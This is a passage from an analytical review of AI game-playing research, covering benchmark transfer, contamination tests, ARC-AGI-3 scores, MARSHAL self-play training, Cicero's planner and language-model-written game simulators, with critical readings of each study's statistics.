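The developer must also decide how to represent the game as numbers, and a poor representation can limit the agent however long it trains. Adding a better summary of the opponents' hidden statistics raised the win rate of PokaiTrainer's agent by 8 to 12 percentage points in tests against an older agent. In Exploding Kittens, a player who can cancel an action with a Nope should know which card the opponent has played, but the input to Ananda Kumar's network indicates only that some action is pending. This omission affects 11% of the network's decisions.

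Records of human play save some of this effort when they exist. Metamon could start from more than a decade of Pokémon battles, although its developers had to reconstruct what each player could see. A newly invented game has no such records, and its designer may not have written a simulator either. AI can do some of the programming. Yu used Claude to write code, suggest experiments and help design the search method, but designed the battle engine without it.

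## Does a language model carry skill from one game to another?

A language model can attempt a new game without a new simulator or another training run. People who call this generality may mean any of three things. One is that models good at other tasks, such as mathematics and coding, will also play games well. Another is that a model can learn a game it has never encountered. The third, claimed by some researchers, is that training a model on games makes it better at other games, and even at tasks that aren't games.

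### Do ordinary test scores predict play?

Karten and colleagues compared 16 language models' results in Pokémon battles with the same models' scores on standard benchmarks, taken from BenchPress, a table covering 83 models and 49 benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks give much the same information about a model. Scores on five of them can predict scores on the other 44 to within about seven points, and two underlying factors explain 91% of the variation.

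The same two factors explain only 27% of the variation in battling GXE. The researchers also calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The highest correlation between battling and any benchmark was 0.77, and the average, ignoring sign, was 0.45. The researchers conclude that battling is "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to standard benchmarks.

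That is too strong. With only 16 models, two unrelated tests would show a correlation of about 0.2 on average, ignoring the sign, so 0.45 is more than twice what chance would give. The 0.77 correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because it is the highest of 49. But if all 16 models had a score on that benchmark, chance would make at least one of the 49 correlations that high no more than about 3% of the time.

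The sample is also too small to show how strong the relationship is. Even ignoring the selection, with 16 models the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.77, and about zero to nearly 0.8 for a correlation of 0.45. The 27% is just as uncertain, since two random variables fitted to 16 scores would explain about 13% of the variance on average.

These figures may understate the strength of the true relationship for two other reasons. Some models played very few battles, which makes their results noisy, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. Every model also played with a harness, which may have hidden some of the differences between them.

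The evidence better supports a narrower version of the claim, that scores on other benchmarks predict each other very well but predict Pokémon battling much less well. Karten and colleagues suggest a plausible reason: the questions in a coding or mathematics test are independent, while a mistake in a battle affects every later turn. A model's benchmark scores are therefore some guide to how well it will battle, but measuring that still requires actual battles.

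### Games that a model has already read about

A language model that plays chess well may be working out good moves or reusing openings and plans from its training data, and its results alone don't show which.

Researchers call this problem contamination. In *Cards Against Contamination*, Alrashed, Wang and Orabona (2026) searched C4, a large collection of web text used for training, and found that it contains even games that researchers use as tests, such as Zork and other text adventures.

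They also trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, to measure how much a little exposure to a game can help. Of the 10,000 training examples, 2,000 were recorded games of a card game with commentary on each move, and the rest were ordinary chat. The model's win rate against a fixed program rose from 16% to 30%, although the examples didn't include the particular games it later played. Dealing new hands or generating new boards therefore doesn't remove this advantage, because the same strategy still works.

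A language model that has read about a game may still play it badly. Karten and colleagues point out that a model may know Pokémon's type chart and damage formula but fail to use them to make good decisions over a whole battle. In Exploding Kittens, both language models neglected the strongest move even though the rule allowing it was in the prompt.

Alrashed and colleagues built a card game, TCG-Bench, to reduce contamination. Each player starts with 10 life points and plays cards that attack the opponent or interfere with the opponent's cards. The game software is public, but the 30 test cards are private, and a model reads their descriptions only when it plays. If the cards leak, the researchers can replace them. The game resembles *Magic: The Gathering*, so it tests how models handle new cards more than how they handle a new kind of game.

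The opponent is a simple search program. For each legal move, it plays the game to the end at random k times, then picks the move that won most often. Against 17 models, mostly from 2025, the results were:

| Random playouts per move (k) | Models' average win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% |
| 5 | 13.1% |
| 100 | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

Bigger models weren't reliably better. The correlation between size and win rate was only 0.31, and Qwen3-32B did better than Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large.

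Much of this apparent weakness came from formatting. In the main tests, a model had to put its move between two markers, and the software played a random legal move if it found no valid one there. When the researchers instead accepted the last legal move mentioned anywhere in the answer, Qwen3-235B's win rate against the k = 2 opponent rose from about 20% to about 33%.

This also casts doubt on their conclusion that the models play worse than a random player. If Qwen3-235B's choices were worse than random, it should have lost more often when the software played those choices instead of random moves.

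Longer reasoning helped only against the weakest opponent. Gemini 2.5 Flash won 52% of its games at k = 1 with its "thinking" mode on and 46% with it off. At k = 5, it won 11% with thinking and 17% without. These models are now well out of date, so the results are weak evidence about how the best current models would play with new cards.

### Games that come without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the organisation ARC Prize released in March 2026, goes further than TCG-Bench by leaving out the rules. At each step, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It gets no description of the objects on the grid or the goal, so it has to try things, see what changes and work out what counts as success.

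The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. This excludes people who failed the level, so the baseline is somewhat better than a typical person's performance. An agent that finishes every level in no more actions than the baseline scores 100%.

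The original baseline was the second-best person's result on each level. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, this meant one lucky run could set the standard for everybody. Changing the baseline made high scores easier to get, but ARC Prize announced the change in April, before language models made nearly all of their progress.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was very fast. The best verified score at the launch in March was 0.51%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* put GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a new record of 30.2% on 24 July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another in September. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by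 December.

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The standard one keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6. So GPT-6 Astra could evidently work out the rules of these games, and it scored lower with the standard harness mostly because it lost information between steps.

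With the fuller memory, GPT-6 Astra scored almost as well with its reasoning effort set to "none" (96.7%) as at the maximum (98.6%), so more reasoning doesn't explain the top scores. The setting mattered much more with notes alone, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

At its maximum setting with the fuller memory, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not succeed by trying everything. It took notes on each game in a shorthand of its own. One note records the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player is facing and that the player is carrying nothing. In a separate test where it could run code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to deal with combat and moving guards.

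This is strong evidence that a frontier model can learn small, unfamiliar games quickly. The skill that carries over seems to be a way of investigating a game, since the rules are new each time. Some of the skill may be specific to the benchmark, because developers can practise on sample games that ARC Prize publishes in the same format.

The games are also much simpler than they could be. ARC Prize acknowledges that they involve no chance and that their goals are fixed. They have no opponent looking for habits to exploit. GPT-6 Astra's score therefore doesn't show how well it would play a newly invented card game against a strong player.

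### Learning agents on the same games

Conventional reinforcement learning is badly suited to ARC-AGI-3, because every practice move counts as an action. A specialist may need a million matches to learn even a simple card game, while a person may learn an ARC-AGI-3 game within one attempt. However, StochasticGoose, from the company Tufa Labs, won the 2025 preview contest without a language model. It trained a small network during play to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored about 13%.

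Tufa Labs then switched to a language model. ARC Prize (2026) gave the company its first mid-contest prize of 2026 for "The Duck", a small open model that plays by writing and running code. Tufa Labs also won the final contest in December, with a score of 72.56%. Entries had to run offline, which ruled out commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It used a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and ran on one graphics card for nine hours. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a short series of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files.

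Frieder's system learns differently from StochasticGoose. It keeps everything it learns about a test game in its prompt and files, and doesn't change the model's weights in response to the game. However, one of the selected submissions switched after six hours to weights that Frieder had trained through reinforcement learning on recordings of the agent at work.

### How MARSHAL trains a language model on games

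A model that can learn a new game by exploring it might get better at this through practice at other games. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, through self-play to test whether such practice carries over.

They used three simple games for training and kept three harder relatives for testing:

| Kind of game | Training | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
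| Everything visible, opposed players | Noughts and crosses | Connect Four |
| Hidden cards, opposed players | Kuhn poker, with three cards | Leduc hold'em, with six cards and two betting rounds |
| Hidden cards, players on the same side | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi, with more colours and bigger hands |

In Hanabi, each player sees the other's cards but not their own, so the two have to give each other hints to play cards in the right order.

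On every turn, the model receives the rules, the current state and the legal moves, then writes its reasoning and a move. It earns most of its reward from the game, for example by winning at noughts and crosses, winning chips at poker or scoring a point for each card that the Hanabi partners play correctly.

Two further rewards are unrelated to strategy. A correctly formatted answer earns 0.05, while an invalid one loses the model 10 points, far more than any game is worth, and ends the game. The model also earns up to 0.5 per turn for a short answer. This bonus shrinks as the answer gets longer and disappears at 2,048 tokens.

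The training algorithm then has to decide which turns deserve credit. For each turn, it adds up all rewards from that turn to the end of the game, giving a total R. The turn's score is

R − average R for players in the same role

Suppose two Hanabi partners play one card correctly on turn 3 and another on turn 7, and the average R is 0.8. Ignoring the smaller rewards, R is 2 for the first three turns, 1 for turns 4 to 7 and 0 after that. Subtracting the average gives scores of +1.2, +0.2 and −0.8. Moves after turn 7 get no credit for cards already played.

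Averaging by role matters when one side has an advantage. Suppose that in noughts and crosses, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the first player averages +0.6 and the second −0.6. Measured against these averages, a draw scores −0.6 for the first player and +0.6 for the second. With one shared average, a draw would score zero for both, although it is a good result only for the second player.

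Finally, the algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning and moves from turns with positive scores, and less likely to produce those from turns with negative scores. It limits how much each update can change the model. The full training run had 200 updates, each based on 384 records of one player's side of a game.

### Better strategy or better answers?

The model trained on all three games improved at all three held-out games. Yuan and colleagues scored performance from 0, the worst they saw, to 100, the best possible. The model rose from about 26 to 55 at Leduc hold'em, from 14 to 37 at Simple Hanabi (from 0.8 to about 2.2 points per game, out of a possible 6) and from 16 to 20 at Connect Four. At Connect Four, it still won only about one game in five against a search program that ran just ten simulations per move.

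Some of these gains may come from giving shorter, valid answers. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training models on noughts and crosses alone, with and without the reward for short answers.

| Test game | Untrained | Trained on noughts and crosses | Same, with no reward for short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 16 | 23 | 23 |
| Leduc hold'em | 26 | 43 | 29 |
| Mini Hanabi | 30 | 50 | 38 |
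| Simple Hanabi | 14 | 30 | 20 |

Without the reward for short answers, most of the improvement at poker and Hanabi disappeared. The model trained without it lost 20% of its Mini Hanabi games because an answer was too long, compared with 10% for the model trained with it. If those games scored zero, they account for a little under half of the difference between the two versions.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model learns planning skills from noughts and crosses that also help it in Hanabi. But the two games have little in common, and concise answers are useful in both, so the model may have improved at Hanabi by learning to be concise. The improvement in Connect Four is better evidence of transferred strategy, though it was small. Like noughts and crosses, Connect Four is about making and blocking lines, and the improvement didn't depend on the reward for short answers.

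Longer reasoning is an unlikely explanation for any of this, since the training rewarded the model for writing less.

Training on games can also make a model less general. Yuan and colleagues trained one version to play Kuhn poker against a fixed equilibrium opponent rather than against itself. It played that game fairly well, but it lost every test game of noughts and crosses and scored zero at Hanabi. These scores suggest it was giving invalid answers, because even a weak player would normally draw an occasional game of noughts and crosses or play a card correctly in Hanabi.

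A version trained on noughts and crosses against a fixed search program became better at that game than the self-play version, but its Connect Four score fell from the untrained model's 16 to 13.

### From games to mathematics

Yuan and colleagues also gave their models seven tests of mathematics and general knowledge, with no further training. They ran each model both alone and as several copies that debate an answer (in MAD) or cooperate (in AutoGen). They compared MARSHAL with SPIRAL, an earlier method from 2025 by Bo Liu and colleagues that uses self-play only in competitive games.

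| Average over seven tests | Untrained | SPIRAL | MARSHAL, all three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60.7% | 63.8% | 62.8% |
| MAD (debate) | 72.5% | 73.4% | 76.0% |
| AutoGen (cooperation) | 79.1% | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The gains when a model works alone are less impressive than they look. Most of MARSHAL's gain comes from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where training raised its score from 39.8% to 52.0%. On the other six tests, the average gain was 0.4 points. In the debate system, the untrained model scored 80.7% on AQuA. It seems unlikely that debating doubled its ability at algebra, so many of its correct answers were probably marked wrong when it worked alone because of their format or length.

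On two of the other six tests, the model working alone did worse after training. It got one fewer of the 30 questions right on AIME, a mathematics competition. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, fell from 39.4% to 34.8%, or by about nine questions. SPIRAL and all three of MARSHAL's single-game models also scored below the untrained model. Each drop could be luck, but there is no sign that the training improved the models' scientific knowledge.

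In the debate system, MARSHAL's score on the same science questions rose from 37.9% to 45.5%. Yuan and colleagues sorted the errors by type to find out why. Basic failures, such as bad formatting and repeated loops, fell by about 7 percentage points. Interaction failures, such as ignoring the other debater or drifting off the task, fell by 11.5 points. The training seems to have made the model better at taking part in a discussion, partly because it followed the format more reliably.

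Yuan and colleagues report their largest gain, 10 points, on AIME in the cooperative system, but that is only 20 correct answers instead of 17, which could easily be luck. The averages are more convincing. When the researchers repeated the training with Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size, its average rose by 2.6 points in debate and 3.9 in cooperation, similar to the smaller model's gains.

It is less clear that the kind of game matters. Yuan and colleagues argue that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for cooperation. The model trained only on Hanabi, a cooperative game, gained less in debate than the two trained only on competitive games. But in the cooperative system, the model trained only on Kuhn poker had the same average as the Hanabi model.

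SPIRAL's results are another reason to doubt that strategic skill explains the gains outside games. The trained model's average on the seven tests was higher than the untrained model's in all three settings, but it played worse at both kinds of poker, so better poker doesn't explain its improved answers to mathematics questions. At Leduc hold'em, it lost about 0.79 chips per game to a near-equilibrium opponent, compared with 0.66 for the untrained model.

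Researchers could test the alternative explanation by training a control model on the same games, with the same rewards for valid and short answers, but with wins and losses assigned at random. If the control improved as much at mathematics as MARSHAL did, learning to win games could not be the cause. Repeating the experiment with a frontier model would also be worthwhile, because such a model probably makes fewer formatting mistakes and so has less to gain from correcting them.

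## Can a language model and a specialist be combined?

MARSHAL trained one general model on several games. Developers can also keep a language model and a specialist separate and divide the work between them. They have done this in three main ways: using reinforcement learning to refine a language model's rough solution, pairing a language model with a game-trained planner during play, and having a language model build the specialist.

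### Heatz: scripts first, then practice

Heatz, which won the PokéAgent race, used a method that its developer, Junik Bae, calls Scripted Policy Distillation. The method deals with a basic problem in reinforcement learning: an agent learns very little until it earns a reward. If a reward required ten correct button presses in a row and there were eight buttons, an agent pressing buttons at random would succeed about once in a billion attempts.

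In Bae's method, as Karten and colleagues describe it, a language model first divides the route into subgoals, then writes a short piece of code for each one to check whether the agent has reached it. This gives the agent many nearer goals instead of one distant one, and no person has to watch to see whether it succeeds.

The language model then writes a script for each subgoal. The script picks which button to press in each state of the game. If the script runs out of time, the model reads a log of what happened and rewrites either the script or the subgoal. Each script specifies what to log, which keeps the logs short. Scripts can also query a small vision model, Qwen3-VL-8B, about the screen when the game data lacks something they need. By the end of this stage, the system can reach every subgoal, though not always efficiently.

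Next, a network learns to imitate the choices of the successful scripts. It responds faster than they do, but so far it has only learned to copy them.

Reinforcement learning then lets the network improve on the scripts. The algorithm learns to estimate how much future reward pressing each button will bring, using a store of past play that already contains the scripts' successful runs. At first, the script also makes 10% of the choices during practice. This share gradually falls to zero, so the agent gets help while it is weak and can depart from the script later. The shorter routes and skipped battles came from this stage.

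Heatz was ahead of Hamburg PokéRunners, whose networks learned without such scripts, but the two teams' networks and training also differed in other ways, so the lead doesn't measure what the language model contributed. Timing the scripts on their own and training Heatz's networks without them would be better tests.

### Cicero: a planner that negotiates

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, is the best-known agent to combine a planner and a language model during play. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private before each turn, then all move at once, and they don't have to keep their promises.

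Cicero first predicted what each player would do, based on the board and the conversations so far. Its planner then looked for good moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to. A language model wrote messages consistent with this plan, and filters threw out any that were nonsensical or gave away too much. As replies arrived, Cicero updated its predictions and planned again.

The planner couldn't simply look for the strongest moves, because allies have to understand and trust a plan. It therefore gave each action a a probability proportional to

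τ(a) × e^(Q(a) ÷ λ)

where τ(a) is the chance that a human would choose the action, Q(a) is its expected result, and λ sets how closely to follow human habits. Suppose people choose action A 80% of the time and action B 20%, but B has an expected result of 0.5 and A only 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the planner chooses B about 40% of the time. With λ at 0.02, it chooses B 97% of the time.

Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. But both parts of Cicero were specialists. Its language model had about 2.7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on messages from roughly 40,000 Diplomacy games.

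Later work suggests that Cicero's strength came mostly from its planner. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them but was poor at deception and persuasion, so it was winning mainly through its moves. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a harness that drops the trained planner and lets ordinary language models negotiate and play with no special training. This makes it much easier to enter a new model, but removes the part that made Cicero strong.

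### Language models that write simulators

A language model can also turn a game's rules into a program, which a search algorithm then uses to choose moves. This could remove much of the human work that a new game requires. According to *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026), the program must list the legal moves, apply a move, track whose turn it is, assign rewards and show each player only what that player should see. For games with hidden information, it must also be able to generate a complete history that fits what a player has seen. If the program is correct, Monte Carlo tree search can use it with no training.

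*Code World Models for General Game Playing*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested this on ten games, four of them invented by the team. For each game, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules and records of five matches played at random. Software turned those records into tests of the simulator it wrote, and when a test failed, the model received the error message and tried again, up to 500 times. Connect Four took two calls to the model, an invented version of chess took about five, and an invented game called Hand of War took 144.

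The finished agent ran 1,000 simulations before each move. Its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same rules and sample games but chose its moves directly. The table covers 200 games of each type, and any games missing from the totals were draws.

| Game | Invented for the study | Won by the simulator agent | Lost | Wins because Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | No | 200 | 0 | 3 |
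| Backgammon | No | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Generalised noughts and crosses | Yes | 182 | 17 | 0 |
| Generalised chess | Yes | 200 | 0 | 189 |
| Quadranto (hidden information) | Yes | 166 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of War (hidden information) | Yes | 68 | 118 | 16 |

The perfect scores against Gemini 2.5 Pro at backgammon and chess mainly show that Gemini often forfeited by failing to produce a legal move. The contest software didn't give players a list of legal moves, so Gemini had to work them out, while the other agent's simulator listed them. The results at Connect Four, generalised noughts and crosses, and Quadranto are much better evidence that the search chose stronger moves.

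The method also has limits. In Hand of War, the simulator agent forfeited 50 of the games it lost. The model never wrote a correct simulator for gin rummy, even after 500 calls, apparently because the scoring has so many steps. For the hidden-information games, the sample games had also revealed every player's hidden information. Without this help, the agent still won 140 of its 200 games of Quadranto.

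Code alone can stop a language model from making illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program to block them. It worked in all 145 text games they tried, and Flash then outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also had Flash write complete players for 16 one-player games. These programs didn't call a model during play, yet they earned a higher average reward than either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. One-player games are an easier test than poker or Pokémon, though, because there is no opponent to look for a program's weaknesses.

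A specialist can also be trained inside a written simulator. The DeepMind team trained networks this way by reinforcement learning for 10 million steps, always against a random opponent. At Connect Four, the network won 92% of its games against Gemini when it moved first and 2% when it moved second. It lost all 200 games to the search that used the same simulator. Training against copies of itself might have produced a better player, since a random opponent rarely exploits mistakes.

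### A simulator can pass its tests and still lose

The DeepMind team's backgammon simulator predicted 99.93% of test transitions correctly, but in the team's results, the agent that used it won only 15 of 200 games against a search agent that used the real game's code. The paper's text describes the two agents as similarly good, so the figures could contain an error. Even so, a very small flaw in a simulator can make an agent play much worse.

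*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that a simulator can pass its tests and still make an agent play worse. The experiment added a tiebreak rule to a small war game. The rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones. A simulator without the rule passed every check against random games and was right about at least 98% of the positions the search visited. But the agent using it scored 40.4% against an agent with the full rules, while two agents with the full rules scored close to 50% against each other.

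The expected harm from a rule like this is

loss in win rate × (1 − r)^N

where r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and N is the number of games used as checks. With five games and r at 2.5%, there is an 88% chance that no game triggers the rule. With 100 games, the chance falls to 8%.

The language models, from the GPT-5 family, could turn written rules into code, but they didn't work out the missing rule even when given more sample games that showed it in action. A complete description of the rules therefore matters more than a large set of sample games. Checking the simulator on games between strong players also helps. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed to expose this kind of error, the flaw didn't show up in 2,000 random games, but it did when one of them was replaced with a game played by a competent program.

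The language-model calls for all of these experiments cost about $2, so a developer could afford far more checking than the usual handful of random games.

### Coding agents that practise

Coding agents can write a complete player instead of a simulator and improve it by trying it out. Huang and Xiao, whose agents wrote the Civilization and StarCraft II programs, also used an unpublished dungeon game. They tested the finished programs on 80 versions of the game that the agents hadn't seen.

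GPT-6 Astra's programs completed 97.9% of the held-out games on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5's completed none. When models had to write a program in one attempt without playing, the best averaged 27%. Letting them play and revise added 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model.

A session cost about $15 with Astra and $73 with Claude Fable 5. Spending more doesn't guarantee a good program. In one Civilization session, GPT-5.6-Sol worked for about 190 hours and played about 300 versions of its program, but the final version lost all 16 test games. The final programs from two other sessions with the same model and set-up won 12 and 16.

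The agents also tended to check their work on games they had already practised. In 65 of the 91 dungeon-game sessions that the agents ended themselves, they never tried the final program on a new version of the game. Huang and Xiao then split some of Fable 5's sessions in two, giving one half the old test games and the other half new ones. The half with new games produced the better program in all nine completed pairs, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Two other models showed no clear gain, in one case probably because its programs were already close to perfect.

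Sometimes the program that a coding agent writes is used only to train another model. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote new games for the platform Roblox, along with a program to play each one. A separate model then learned to play from the screen by training on recordings of those programs. People still spot-checked the code and a short video of each new game.

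### Who beat Pokémon Red?

In September 2026, a decision model called Jev, from the company TypeSafe, finished Pokémon Red in under a week. Jev takes a description of a situation and a list of options, then gives the odds for each. It isn't a language model, but *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that one, Claude Opus 5, helped it through dead ends. The result therefore doesn't show that a general model succeeded on its own where chatbots had struggled for months.

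Hand-written code also found the paths and supplied the goals. Mathiesen, the project's developer, admits in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide." Pokémon Red is forgiving for an agent with good directions, because losing a battle usually only delays it. The run shows that the whole system could finish the game, but not how much Jev's decisions helped.

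A small poker test gives some reason for doubt. backnotprop (2026), in *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, gave Jev a straight and told it that the opponent held a flush, which beats a straight. A separate program had done all the arithmetic. In all five runs, Jev judged that it was ahead and bet everything. This is a basic mistake, though a single hand is little evidence of how well Jev plays poker in general.

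Other Pokémon projects raise the same problem. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the developer rejected an outside walkthrough to keep the test fair, so the model relied on its own, often faulty, memory of the game. When Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red, its harness allowed more button presses per turn than before. *a year late claude finally beats pokemon* describes the win as a clear improvement, but suggests that the model probably needed more presses than its predecessor to make the same progress. According to *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*, some harnesses labelled "vision-only" actually read the player's coordinates from the game's memory.

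The simplest way to measure Jev's contribution would be to replace it with a program that picks at random from the same lists. If that program also finished the game in about a week, most of the success would be due to the code and Claude. "PokéChamp" reports a similar test, of a bot that used only the damage calculation.

### Does a builder of specialists count as a generalist?

The argument that they can be combined is that a single system can handle many games without human work on each one. It takes a description of a game and an interface, and after some time produces a player. AlphaZero's training method was also general in this sense, but people had to supply a simulator for every game. A language model that writes the simulator removes that step.

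The argument that they cannot be combined is that the playing skill still comes from practice or search on the particular game. Programs written after practice do much better than programs written in one attempt, which supports this. The finished programs are also narrow, as Astra's Civilization and StarCraft II programs were.

Practice alone seems a poor reason to exclude a system, since people also have to practise a new game. The amount of practice it needs matters more. A system that plays well after seeing five random games has brought more general ability to the task than one that needs a million games. It therefore seems reasonable to call the whole builder a generalist if it stays the same from game to game and nobody helps it, although the program it builds is still a specialist.

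To tell how general a builder is, a contest would have to record every practice game, including those played inside a simulator the system wrote. It would also have to record all human help, even spot checks and bug reports, and the cost of both building and playing. The organisers should publish the result of every session, because a team that ran three and reported only the best could hide a complete failure.

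They should also record what information the finished player receives. *Game2Player* (2026) compares programs written by coding agents with four vision-language models across 50 games. The programs may receive exact positions and speeds, which the vision-language models have to estimate from the screen. Better information could therefore partly explain any lead the programs have.

Suppose two builders each win 70% of their games at a newly invented card game. One saw five sample games, spent $20 and had no help. The other played a million practice games while its developer spent a weekend fixing the simulator. Their results are tied, but the first builder has a much stronger claim to be a generalist.
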